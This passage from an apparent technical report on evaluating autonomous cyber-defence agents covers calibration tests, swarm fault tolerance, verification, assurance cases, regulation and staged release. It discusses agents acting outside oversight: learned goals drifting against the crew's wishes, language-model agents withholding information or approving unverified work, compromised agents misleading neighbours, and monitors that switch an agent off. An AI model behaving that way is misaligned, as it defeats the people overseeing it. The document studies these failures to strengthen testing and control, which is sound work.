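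3. Report the success rate at each confidence level and at early and late stages of a patrol, along with the AUC and the error rate among accepted cases. Compare them with a constant estimate and with one based only on the time elapsed.
4. Change the conditions deliberately, one at a time. For example, after the software update that lowered the chance of compromise following an alert from 47% to 18%, an estimator passes if its output falls to about 18% or if it warns that something has changed. It fails if it continues to output 47% without a warning.
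5. Plant unfamiliar cases, some harmful and some harmless. A detector that flags 18 of 20 new kinds of malware looks impressive until it also flags 17 of 20 harmless software updates.
6. Run live spot checks, mainly at the confidence levels where the agent would act alone. Choose the cases at random, because developers might unintentionally pick the easy ones. Sixty trials gave a margin of about 12 percentage points in the example above, and halving it would take 240.
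7. Compare the outcomes of complete patrols when the agent uses the estimator, when it always acts alone and when it refers the same share of cases at random. Use real crew members with their normal duties, since a simulated helper who answers at once and is always right will make any estimator look good.

Simulation can handle the first five steps and can reject many bad estimators cheaply. With a calibration error of 0.06 and an AUC of 0.75, the estimator in the worked example would probably have passed most of those steps, and only the live trials revealed its problems. The last step can also reject an estimator whose confidence estimates are accurate. For example, if the crew needs four minutes to answer each request and the malware spreads in two, the patrols may go better if the agent never asks.

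## Judging a swarm as a whole

Military vehicles usually travel in groups. Suppose ten of them form a convoy, each with its own copy of agent B, and the agents exchange warnings and help to repair one another's computers. Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, expect cyber-defence agents to work in swarms, which coordinate as equals, or in cohorts, which have a chain of command. They also expect *emergent behaviour*, which results from how members interact and is not found in any single member's goals or rules. They see it as a possible advantage because it would be hard for enemy malware to predict, but it would also be hard for an evaluator to predict.

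### How sound agents can fail together

Suppose three of the vehicles carry long-range radios, and the convoy needs at least one of those radios to contact headquarters. Outside combat, agent B should isolate a radio after an alert, and its tests reward it for doing so. If a faulty update makes the detectors raise alerts on all three radios at once, three agents each isolate a radio, as they should, and the convoy loses contact. A test with one vehicle cannot reveal this failure because it includes no other radios.

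Agents that lose contact with each other may both restore the same computer, or each may leave the job to the other. A compromised member can send false warnings to neighbours that trust it. Too much distrust is also dangerous. In the NATO group's scenario, an agent overwrote a neighbour after receiving a message with an invalid signature. If a faulty link corrupts signatures in both directions, two healthy agents could try to overwrite each other.

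### Measures for the group

An evaluator of the convoy needs outcome measures that no single agent has:

- Mission result: the share of missions on which the convoy had every service it needed, including a link to headquarters.
- Coverage: the share of computers that at least one working agent is watching.
- Duplicated or conflicting actions: for example, one agent isolates a computer while another is restoring it.
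- Time to agree: the delay between the first alert and the moment when all the agents in contact act on the same view of the attack.
- Decline: the mission result with ten working agents, with nine, and so on down.
- Contribution: the mission result with a given member, minus the result without it.

An evaluator who removes agents one at a time can miss what they contribute, because one agent may cover for another. Suppose the convoy succeeds on 94% of missions, and still does when the evaluator removes either agent 3 or agent 7. If both agents watch the same gateway, removing them together might lower the success rate to 70%. The evaluator therefore has to remove some pairs as well as single agents.

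Landolt, Würsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* that cooperating agents often train on a shared reward, and that it is hard to tell how much each agent's actions contributed to it.

The evaluator also has to decide when to measure the swarm's performance. Winfield and Nembrini (2005) point out in *Safety in Numbers* that simple robots often cannot tell when they have finished. Robots that gather pucks into a cluster may later break it up and build another elsewhere, so the score depends on when the evaluator measures it.

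### Three agents and one shared fault

Suppose three agents watch the same computer, and each misses an intruder 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss together with probability

$$0.1^3 = 0.001,$$

or one time in a thousand. Now suppose a fifth of each agent's misses come from a fault that they share. This fault blinds all three on 2% of intrusions. On the other 98%, each agent misses about 8.2% of the time by itself, which keeps its total at 10%. The chance that all three miss is now

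$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.082^3 \approx 0.0205.$$

The group misses about 20 times as many intruders as it would if the agents failed independently, although each agent's own score is the same. Adding agents would hardly help, because ten agents with the shared fault would still all miss about one intruder in 50, compared with one in ten billion for ten independent agents.

Copies of one learned policy are likely to share faults because they have the same weights. If the policy never learned to recognise a certain kind of malware, every copy has the same gap. The copies may see different alerts or draw different random actions, but neither helps much if the policy almost never responds to that malware. Sharing a policy still appeals to developers, and Landolt and colleagues list it among the ways to make training manageable for large groups.

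To measure the shared fraction, an evaluator can expose all three agents to the same 1,000 intrusions and count how many all three miss. If each agent misses 100, independent failures would produce an average of one joint miss. Under the model above, 21 joint misses would imply a shared fraction of about a fifth, with a 95% interval from roughly an eighth to a third.

Some of those 21 intrusions may be hard for any agent. The evaluator can repeat the test with three policies trained separately, and then with policies that also use different detectors. If joint misses fall from 21 to 8 when only the training changes, copying the policy caused most of the joint misses. If all the intrusions come from the simulator in which the agents trained, neither comparison will expose failures on malware that nobody modelled, because it will be missing from both the training and the test.

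### Why a half-broken robot is worse than a dead one

Winfield and Nembrini studied a swarm of robots that stay together by radio, move towards a beacon and surround it, as such a swarm might one day do to contain an oil spill. They listed six faults a robot could have and worked out how each would affect five swarm behaviours if fewer than 5% of the robots had it.

| Fault | What happens | Behaviours affected, out of five |
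|---|---|---|
| Motors | Robot anchors the swarm | 3 seriously |
| Communications | Robot wanders off | 5 slightly |
| Avoidance sensors | Robot may hit obstacles or the target | 2 slightly |
| Beacon sensor | Almost nothing | 0 |
| Control software | Robot wanders off or anchors the swarm | 3 seriously, 2 slightly |
| Everything | Robot becomes an obstacle | 0 |

Only 6 of the 30 combinations are serious. Total failure of a robot is the least harmful fault, because the other robots drive around it. But a robot with broken motors and a working radio still counts as a member of the swarm, so its neighbours try to stay near it.

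This table comes mostly from careful reasoning, with some support from simulation, and it leaves out outside disturbances such as radio noise. Such a table takes little work to make, and the convoy's evaluator could make one. An agent that crashes stops sending messages, and its neighbours can take over its work. An agent whose detector has failed but which still reports "all clear" is like the robot with broken motors, because its neighbours will not take over monitoring its computers.

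Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, then measured the effect on ten real robots. Each robot can tell whether it has a direct view of a beacon, but not where the beacon is. Robots with a view keep slightly further from their neighbours, and this small difference moves the whole swarm towards the beacon. One robot cannot do this alone, and the experiments suggested that at least five are needed.

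The researchers disabled robots and timed how long the rest took to leave them behind, running each case ten times. The swarm would take 328 seconds to pass a robot that did not slow it at all.

| Failure | Mean time to escape |
|---|---|
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds, but 4 of 10 runs never reached the beacon |

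### How a larger swarm can be less reliable

The usual argument for the reliability of swarms is that if each of $N$ robots fails with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $p^N$, which soon becomes tiny. That assumes a single surviving robot could do the job. Bjerknes and Winfield instead require at least $k$ of the $N$ robots to be working. If $r$ is the chance that a robot survives for a time $t$, the swarm's reliability is

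$$R = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i} r^i (1-r)^{N-i}, \qquad r = e^{-t/M},$$

where $M$ is a robot's mean time to failure. They took $M$ to be 8 hours, from a study of other robots, and set $k$ at 90% of the swarm because ten robots always coped with one motor failure but not with two.

They set $t$ to the time the swarm needs to escape a failed robot. A swarm's width is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ and its speed to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the time it needs to move half its width is proportional to $N$. Ten robots took a measured 879 seconds, so $t = 87.9N$ seconds. Putting these values into the formula gives the following results.

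| Robots | Time to escape | Expected failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 17 | 8 | under 0.01 |

Doubling the swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate. But it also doubles the number of robots that can fail and the time they have to fail, so expected failures grow almost fourfold. More reliable robots allow a larger swarm. With a mean time to failure of 24 hours, a swarm can have about 70 robots, instead of 20, before its reliability drops to 0.9.

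The exact figures deserve little trust, because nobody ran 40 robots and the model assumes that every failure is of the worst kind and that the 90% rule holds at any size. The mechanism is more convincing, and it should apply to any group in which recovery slows down as members join. The measurement that matters for the convoy is how long the agents take to agree that one of them has failed, at several group sizes. Bjerknes and Winfield respond to doubts about generality by arguing, fairly, that one counterexample refutes the claim that swarms are robust by default.

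They suggest that robots should learn to detect failed neighbours and limit their influence, rather like an immune system. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes dealing with gradual faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, this did at least as well as waiting for a failure.

### Searching for combinations of faults

A simulator can look for the faults that break a particular group. Suppose any of ten agents can develop one of six faults at any of 100 time steps. That makes 6,000 possible single faults, and at one second per run an evaluator could try them all in under two hours. With faults in two agents there are

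$$45 \times 6^2 \times 100^2 = 16.2 \text{ million}$$

combinations, which would take about six months.

The evaluator can instead adapt adaptive stress testing, the guided search from the earlier section on failures. The search program selects which agents fail, how and when, and which messages get lost. It needs a score that shows progress towards a disaster before one happens, such as the smallest number of long-range radios working at any moment. A failure analysis like Winfield and Nembrini's can direct the search towards partial faults first. If the search finds a disaster that involves five faults, the evaluator should remove them one at a time and rerun the mission, because two of them may have been enough to cause it.

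To test how a swarm handles a compromised member, the evaluator should train an adversary that controls one agent and everything it sends. A compromised agent can send false information when it will do the most harm, which random faults are unlikely to reproduce. If the adversary finds no failures, that is still only weak evidence that none exist, for the same reasons as when testing a single agent.

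### Checking every run of a model

*Model checking* examines every run that a mathematical model allows. Its probabilistic version also calculates how likely each result is. Both are difficult to apply to swarms because the models are so large. If each of 100 robots can be in one of five states, such as searching or resting, the swarm has $5^{100}$, or about $10^{70}$, possible states.

Konur, Dixon and Fisher avoid this in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* by tracking only how many robots are in each state, not which ones. That leaves about 4.6 million combinations for 100 robots, before the model adds details such as energy. They applied the method to robots that use energy searching for food and gain energy when they bring it home. In one scenario, food became scarcer over time and the swarm started with 2 million units of energy. The checker confirmed that swarms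 of 100 to 500 robots would never fall below 1.9 million units within the time limit.

Counting robots works only if they are identical and independent, and this model also leaves out the effort they spend avoiding each other. Its equations track the average number of robots, rounded to whole robots, so they hide most of the unlucky outcomes an evaluator would want to know about. Independence is the weakest assumption for the convoy, because copies of one policy tend to make mistakes together.

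### A proof for any number of members

A result for a swarm of 100 robots does not cover a swarm of 101, so *parameterised verification* tries to prove a property for every swarm size at once. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) model a few robots exactly and replace all the others with one abstract agent. This agent records which states are occupied by at least one of the other robots, but not how many robots are in each, so it stays the same size as the swarm grows.

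If the property holds in this abstract model, it holds for every larger swarm. If it fails, the failure may come from the abstraction, which allows some behaviour that no real swarm could show. The program then searches for a *cutoff*, a group size at which adding more members stops changing the answer. Once it finds one, it needs to check only the sizes up to that point.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested an algorithm that is supposed to keep robots together. A robot that loses contact with the group turns round, and when it is back in contact it turns left or right at random. They modelled it on a grid of 25 squares and asked whether every robot would always regain contact eventually. The cutoff, the swarm size beyond which adding robots doesn't change the result, was three. The property held for two robots but not for three, so it fails for every larger swarm too. In one run where it fails,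 two robots set off to the east and stay together for ever, while the third starts west, turns round and never catches up. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes, whereas checking seven robots directly ran out of time.

In a later paper, *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio added faults, such as a robot that cannot turn or fails to detect its neighbours. They found that the working robots stay connected in this sense, at any swarm size, if one robot in four is faulty, but not if one in three is. The algorithm does better here than in the earlier result, where it failed even without faults, because in the later model the robots begin in contact with each other and between them face in every direction. The guarantee therefore covers only swarms that start this way.

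Both models contain only hand-written rules. In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell extended the method to agents that use a neural network to interpret their situation. In their test game, agents lose health when they guard the colony and regain it when they rest, and everyone who is alive loses health if nobody guards. They showed that a colony needs at least three agents for two of them to have *some* way of surviving for three to five steps. A guarantee that agents *will* survive failed after a single step, because the rules let every volunteer rest instead of guarding. The network had two hidden layers of four neurons each, and some checks at six steps timed out after an hour. Agent B, with 50,000 weights and 100-minute patrols, is far beyond this scale.

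All of these methods assume that the members are built from one template, or at most a few, and interact in a small number of fixed ways. The convoy's ten copies of agent B meet the first condition. But the evaluator might well want several different policies to reduce shared blind spots, and each additional policy makes the proof harder. A sensible compromise is to prove properties of the rules the agents share, such as the protocol for deciding who restores a computer, and to leave the policies to testing. For example, the evaluator could try to prove that the protocol never lets two agents overwrite each other, whatever actions their policies produce.

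### AERoS and the swarm in the cloakroom

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) offers a process for deciding which group properties to check. It has six stages: set the scope, write safety requirements for the swarm, specify the data and tests, design the behaviour, verify it, and deploy it. The paper's example is a swarm of robots that stores and fetches coats at public events.

The way the requirements are written is probably the most useful part. They set separate limits for when everything works, when some robots have faults, and for the worst acceptable case. Without faults, there must be fewer than one high-speed collision a day. When a tenth of the robots lose communication, such collisions may increase by less than 0.1%. Another requirement, that fewer than five robots may ask a trained person for help at the same time, could be used for the convoy almost word for word.

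Some of the numbers need more thought. If the baseline is less than one collision a day, a 0.1% increase means less than one extra collision in 1,000 days, which no practical trial could detect. AERoS also sets learning aside, and the paper has no worked example of all six stages. AERoS is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that the process makes swarms safer.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, later checked two of the cloakroom requirements: no robot may enter a zone in front of the fire exit, and fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area. They ran 1,000 trials with five robots in a simple simulator and ten in a detailed one, fed the data into a probabilistic model checker, and ran five trials with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

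Robots blocked the fire exit at every level, as expected, since they wandered at random and nothing in their programming made them avoid it. But the blocking lasted longer in reality than in the detailed simulator. A robot was in the forbidden zone for an average of 46 seconds in the simulator and 73 seconds in reality. Two or more robots were in or next to that zone for an average of 11 seconds in the simulator and 44 in reality. These averages are rough because there were so few trials, but a simulator that understates crowding by a factor of four could easily lead testers to approve an unsafe swarm.

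The model checker's agreement with the simulators adds little evidence, because the researchers built its model from averaged simulator data. The model checker did help them notice that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding each other than working, which nobody would see in a test of one robot. The rule about standing still also shows that the meaning of a percentage can change with group size, since one stationary robot is 20% of a swarm of five.

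### Teams of language-model agents

Agents built on language models coordinate by writing to one another, which gives them further ways to fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures found in records of such teams into 14 kinds. Some come from the team's design, as when an agent ignores its assigned role or fails to recognize when to stop. Others arise between agents, as when one withholds information or disregards what another tells it. The rest involve poor checking, such as approving a result without properly verifying it.

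A single agent can also ignore its instructions or stop too early. An evaluator should therefore run one agent on the same tasks, with as much computing time as the whole team gets, to find out which failures come from using a team and whether the team is worth using.

An agent added to check the team's work is not necessarily an independent checker, even if it uses a model from another company. In the 2026 coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues, models from three different developers usually made the same wrong prediction about success. To test each candidate checker, the evaluator can plant a false statement in one agent's message on 100 runs and count how often that statement appears in the team's final answer.

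### From one agent to the full convoy

The cheapest tests should come first, and each step should add one source of trouble.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, with all the earlier tests | Faults in the policy and the code around it | Anything that needs a second agent |
| Two agents, with good and bad links | Conflicting actions, mutual overwriting | Failures that need three, as with the robots on the grid |
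| A model of the shared rules, for any number of agents | Flaws in the protocol at any size | Whatever the model leaves out |
| The full group in simulation, without faults | Poor coverage, shared misses, slow agreement | Errors in the simulator |
| The same group with partial faults, lost messages and a compromised member | Failures that spread | Combinations the search did not reach |
| Smaller and larger groups | Reliability that falls with size | Sizes beyond the largest one tested |
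| A few missions with real vehicles and crews | Crowding, delays and other errors in the simulator | Rare failures |

A mission with a convoy of ten vehicles counts as one trial of the group, not ten, because the vehicles affect each other. To claim that the convoy fails on fewer than 1 mission in 100, the evaluator still needs 299 missions without a failure, and each mission requires ten vehicles.

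At every step with more than one agent, the test is worth repeating with the links between agents switched off. If ten separate agents protect the convoy about as well as ten that cooperate, the evaluator should recommend fielding them without the links. The agents would still share their blind spots, but a compromised agent could no longer mislead its neighbours through the links, and jamming the links would have no effect.

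## Deciding whether the agent is fit for service, and rechecking it after it learns

Someone must use the evaluator's scorecard, proofs, failure-search results, confidence scores and perhaps a convoy report to decide whether the agent is fit for service. The usual tool is an *assurance case*, which consists of a claim about the agent, an argument for that claim, and evidence for each step. It is often called a safety case when the claim is about safety. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a definition that ties the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". A case for one vehicle on patrol therefore doesn't cover the same agent in a convoy.

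### A short case for agent B

The designers might claim that agent B, with one particular weights file and filter, can act without the crew on patrols of up to 100 minutes, with or without jamming, against five known kinds of attacker. They might also claim that it serves the crew better than the simple rule does. The argument for these claims has five branches. The evidence below reuses the invented results given earlier and assumes that the proofs succeeded and the failure search found nothing.

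| Branch | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| The radio stays on in combat | One line in the filter, with tests of each condition; no cuts in 1,000 simulated patrols | The filter needs correct information about combat |
| The crew does better than with the simple rule | 96% mission success against 94%, in simulation | The lead could be as small as 0.1 points |
| Serious failures are rare | The search found none, after finding 12 of 20 planted faults | An evaluator who began at 50% should still see a 29% chance of such a fault |
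| Small detector errors don't change decisions | Proofs for 1,000 recorded observations | The decisions themselves may be wrong |
| B asks for help when it is likely to fail | Calibration error of 0.06 in simulation | 18 of 60 live responses failed at 95% confidence |

The last row contradicts the claim as it stands. At the costs used earlier, acting alone is worthwhile only if fewer than 15% of responses fail, but 30% failed. The designers can build a better estimator or make a weaker claim, for example that B gives useful advice.

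The table omits whether the simulator is valid, but three of its branches depend on this: the comparison with the simple rule, the rarity of failures and the confidence scores. The simulator would be wrong, for example, if it assumed that the detector raises alerts on 10% of clean computers when the real rate is 15%, as in the emulation described earlier.

- The chance that a computer is compromised after an alert is 37%, not 47%, so any confidence estimate that relies on the old figure is too high.
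- A failure that requires five independent false alerts is $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$ times as likely as the search assumed.
- Two false alerts in a row, which make the simple rule restore a clean computer, are 2.25 times as common. Both defenders will probably do worse, and nobody knows whether B's two-point lead will survive.

The line of code in the filter is unaffected, and so are the proofs, which cover every combination of small detector errors, however often each occurs. But counting the other three branches as separate reasons to trust B is the same mistake as counting three copies of one policy as independent lookouts.

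Simulator validity should therefore be a separate claim with its own evidence, such as paired simulated and emulated patrols. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for recording each *defeater*, a doubt that could undermine part of a case. The form lists every part of the argument that the doubt affects, which exposes hidden dependencies and roughly indicates how serious the doubt is. It also records where the doubt came from. The card for the false-alarm rate would list three branches of the argument and cite a measurement as its source, so that doubt deserves more urgent attention than a hypothetical one.

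### AMLAS and SACE

Engineers can use the University of York's AMLAS method to build a safety case during development. The six stages are setting the scope, deriving safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a template for part of the argument, and a bad result can send them back to an earlier stage. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians.

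One of AMLAS's most useful steps is translating a requirement on the system into one that a model can meet. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians in their correct position when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the model, this means that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that fits.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly supervised learning. It assumes that the safety requirements given to that component are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption. York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), addresses this wider case, covering the operating context, the hazardous situations that could arise there, how the system should operate safely in them, and what it does when it leaves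 that context. For the vehicle, AMLAS suits the network that estimates compromise, while SACE would also cover the filter, the crew and the loss of the radio.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to policies like agent B's. It replaces the data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, which an independent team writes. The simulator must meet AMLAS's requirements for data by reproducing real dynamics, covering the operating domain and giving the agent the inputs it will have in service. Because nobody can define the right action in every state, most requirements concern whole sequences of behaviour.

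Imrie and colleagues give the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A third requirement is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". A vehicle that avoids the obstacle on one mission in ten could meet the literal wording. The researchers presumably mean that at most one mission in ten may end in a collision. Someone has to validate the requirements before training begins to catch errors like this.

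### Cases that people write to persuade

People usually write an assurance case to get approval, which makes confirmation bias more likely. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes writers who favour evidence for what they already believe, and links this habit to severe accidents. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

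*Assurance 2.0* (2020) accepts the criticism. It says that competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but that they are usually involved only periodically and mostly towards the end. It therefore recommends that a case's authors search for defeaters throughout, record them in the case, and consider a *countercase*, which argues for the opposite of the main claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that a case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

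The countercase against agent B would be that the crew is better off with the simple rule, because B's two-point lead comes from a simulator with a known error, its most confident live responses failed 30% of the time, and any engineer can read the rule. This is a strong argument that a reader who saw only B's successes would miss. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, engineers have used defeaters on real systems but disagree about how much confidence a resolved one should add. Developers could also fill a case with doubts that are easy to answer, so someone outside their team should write the countercase.

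### Who decides, and on what evidence

The UN rules for driverless vehicles rely mainly on a safety case. Two texts were adopted on 24 June 2026. Regulation No. 185 falls under an agreement that suits countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under another agreement that includes the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that Regulation No. 185 was still a draft. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027, after six months, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Under Global Technical Regulation No. 26, each country decides what to put into its own law.

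According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the draft global rules require a manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in a stated operating domain. The manufacturer must also manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, with regular internal and external audits. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests. Regulators have been drafting a guidance document with examples (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*).

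Once vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, other significant events soon afterwards, and broader trends periodically. Consumer Reports (2026) supports this but wants reports to include the distance driven, since a crash count means little without it. It also warns that a safety case without independent assessment could become "a documentation exercise". This is a particular danger in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The draft's standard of a "competent and careful human driver" also needs objective criteria before anyone can check it.

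The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) puts more weight on tests by people other than the developers. Operational testers must hold back an independent data set that shares no item with the training or earlier test data, includes unfamiliar cases and grows over time. They also need access to the training data and the trained model. The manual has them account for the different models that training twice on the same data can produce. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures mature, so it does not yet cover agent B's policy or an agent built on a language model.

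In 2025, the Department of Defense issued two guidebooks on testing during development, which offer guidance without adding requirements. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends early tests of calibrated trust, emergent behaviour and how people work with the system, to avoid expensive redesign. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that greatly reduce or remove the role of human operators. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a newer manual, 5000.103, sets procedures for cyber testing during the development of all the department's systems.

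| | UN driving rules | US defence manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An approval authority under Regulation 185; each country chooses its own process under the global version | The official responsible for the acquisition, informed by operational testers |
| Main evidence | Safety case, audits, and virtual, track and road tests | Operational tests, including data hidden from developers |
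| Standard | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent, careful driver | Measures chosen for each system and mission |
| After release | Monitoring and reports to authorities | Monitoring, detection of changed data, and criteria for retesting |
| Learning methods | No particular technology required or excluded | Mainly supervised learning |

The broad scope of the UN rules creates a difficulty. At a meeting in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns about cars that use one AI model for the whole driving task, because engineers may be unable to reproduce a decision or find the cause of an accident. An army that wants to field agent B should borrow from both approaches by requiring a written case with reports from service and using independent testers who hide some attackers and network layouts from the designers.

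### Releasing the agent in four stages

The army can set criteria in advance and give agent B more authority as accumulating live evidence shows that the agent meets them, rather than making a single yes-or-no decision. The figures here are illustrative.

| Stage | What B may do | Enter when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running alongside people | Record the action it would take | The case is complete except for live results | B's inputs differ clearly from those in simulation |
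| Advising | Recommend actions to a person | B has proposed no forbidden action on 299 patrols | People accept more than 1 in 10 planted bad recommendations |
| Acting within limits | Isolate or reconnect the navigation computer outside combat | B's advice beats the simple rule in live exercises | More than 15% of a fixed batch of responses fail |
| Acting alone | Take any action the filter allows | The upper 95% limit on live failures is below 15% | B takes a forbidden action, or its inputs leave the approved domain |

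The 299 patrols can rule out, with 95% confidence, forbidden proposals on more than 1 patrol in 100. They give much less evidence about how B responds to attacks. If malware appears on 1 patrol in 100, B will encounter only about three attacks over the 299 patrols, so testers have to plant harmless imitations. Running B alongside the crew also can't show what its actions would have caused. If B would have isolated the radio but the crew leaves it connected, everything B sees afterwards follows from the crew's choice.

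Advice has a different weakness, which is that people tend to rely too heavily on a machine. Hawkins and colleagues mention this tendency, called automation bias. A busy driver who accepts every recommendation has in effect let the agent act alone, so the table includes planted bad advice. Live results then determine the last step. Six failures in 100 responses would give a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the failure rate, which is low enough.

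The vehicle must be able to stop the agent without a radio link. Kott and colleagues want a remote controller to be able to observe and redirect AICA, but they expect jamming to make this impossible much of the time. The vehicle therefore needs a separate monitor that can switch to the simple rule by itself. Testers should trigger that switch during an attack and while B is halfway through restoring a computer.

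### AICA's three options for learning on a mission

Kott and colleagues expect some agents to have little computing power, and they outline three ways to handle learning during a mission.

The version of AICA with **no learning** relies on preloaded databases. Earlier test results still apply to it, though its knowledge can become outdated. But each mission's database package is new. If a package lists the radio computer under the navigation computer's address, B will isolate the wrong machine, even with the same weights that passed every test. The evaluator should check each package against the real network and run a short set of patrols with the package loaded.

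**Learning that doesn't affect behaviour.** The agent studies the malware it meets and reports what it finds, immediately or after the mission, but its own behaviour stays the same. Earlier evidence remains valid if the learning is really separate from the behaviour. Testers can check this by replaying the same observations and random numbers with learning on and off, and requiring identical actions. They also have to measure response times, because learning might take computing power that B needs to answer an alert within two seconds. If designers later use the reports to retrain B, an attacker could stage misleading attacks to influence the next version.

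With full learning, the agent's databases, policy and even its goals can change during the mission, so test results describe the agent only as it was at departure. Only evidence that holds for any policy still applies, such as the filter's rule about the radio or a shield's guarantee. Changing goals are a particular problem because the agent could become steadily better at something the crew doesn't want. Kott and colleagues say that letting AICA learn its own reward may not be appropriate for every use.

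Evaluators can still test full learning if the agent returns to its approved weights, goals and databases after every patrol. Each trial then starts with the same agent and includes whatever it learns during the patrol. Under the earlier conditions, 2,995 patrols without a failure would again support a limit of one failure in a thousand. However, B loses what it learned on each patrol unless the designers approve it as an update.

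The evaluator should also test the learning itself. In the second phase of their development plan, Kott and colleagues want a prototype to restore acceptable performance within a few attempts after the malware changes significantly. Repeating the old attacks afterwards would be a useful addition, because an agent can lose its ability to handle old malware as it adapts to new malware.

### Change plans and retesting

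Before release, the designers and the evaluator should agree on a *change plan* that specifies what may change, which tests each change requires, what counts as a pass, who approves it and how to return to the previous version. For agent B, the plan might allow retraining on new attack records but treat any change to the reward or the filter as creating a new agent that needs a new case. They should agree on the plan this early because everyone involved will want an update to pass once it is ready.

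Some proposals rely mainly on checking the process. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes audits of the documented procedures for repeating verification and validation, controlling configurations and updating the safety case. In October 2026, the Netherlands presented a management system for AI in vehicles that would remove the need to reapprove model updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would save a great deal of work. But KEEP's retrainings showed that one procedure can produce policies of very different quality, so every retrained policy needs its own tests.

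Those tests form the agent's *regression suite*. Suppose the designers retrain B on recent patrols, and the evaluator runs both versions on 1,000 simulated patrols.

| Type of patrol | Patrols | Successes, old B | Successes, retrained B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link works, familiar malware | 700 | 679 (97%) | 693 (99%) |
| Radio link works, malware that sends no traffic | 200 | 184 (92%) | 192 (96%) |
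| Enemy jams the radio | 100 | 97 (97%) | 85 (85%) |
| All patrols | 1,000 | 960 (96%) | 970 (97%) |

The average rises by one point, but patrols with jamming, which the old version handled well, now fail five times as often. This drop in success under jamming is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the recent patrols, a command node always answered B's requests within seconds, so the retrained agent learned to ask and wait. Under jamming, it keeps waiting because no answer arrives.

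The higher average also depends on the mix of patrols. The retrained version gains about 2.4 points when the link works and loses 12 when it doesn't, so it is worse overall if the enemy jams more than about 17% of patrols. Because the enemy decides how often to jam, the evaluator should reject the update. The evaluator would have needed separate results for each type of patrol to discover this weakness.

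Splitting the results too finely causes false alarms. If the evaluator tested each of the 640 combinations of conditions described earlier at the 5% level, about 32 would appear to get worse by chance. The change plan should name a few important groups in advance and require repeated runs for each. It should also limit how many updates the designers can submit. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing and the designers submit 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming independent results. Using fresh hidden cases for the final test reduces this danger. Every failure in service should also become a new case in the suite.

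The agent may also need retesting when nobody has changed it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the environment changes throughout a system's life and that recognising when this happens is difficult. The Department of Defense requires programme managers to set criteria for testing after release, and names new sensors, new data and changing threats among the reasons to evaluate a system again. For the vehicle, the list of triggers should include:

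- New weights, a new version of the detector, or different hardware.
- A new kind of malware, or use outside the approved operating domain.
- A clear change in how often alerts arrive, B asks for help or the filter blocks an action.
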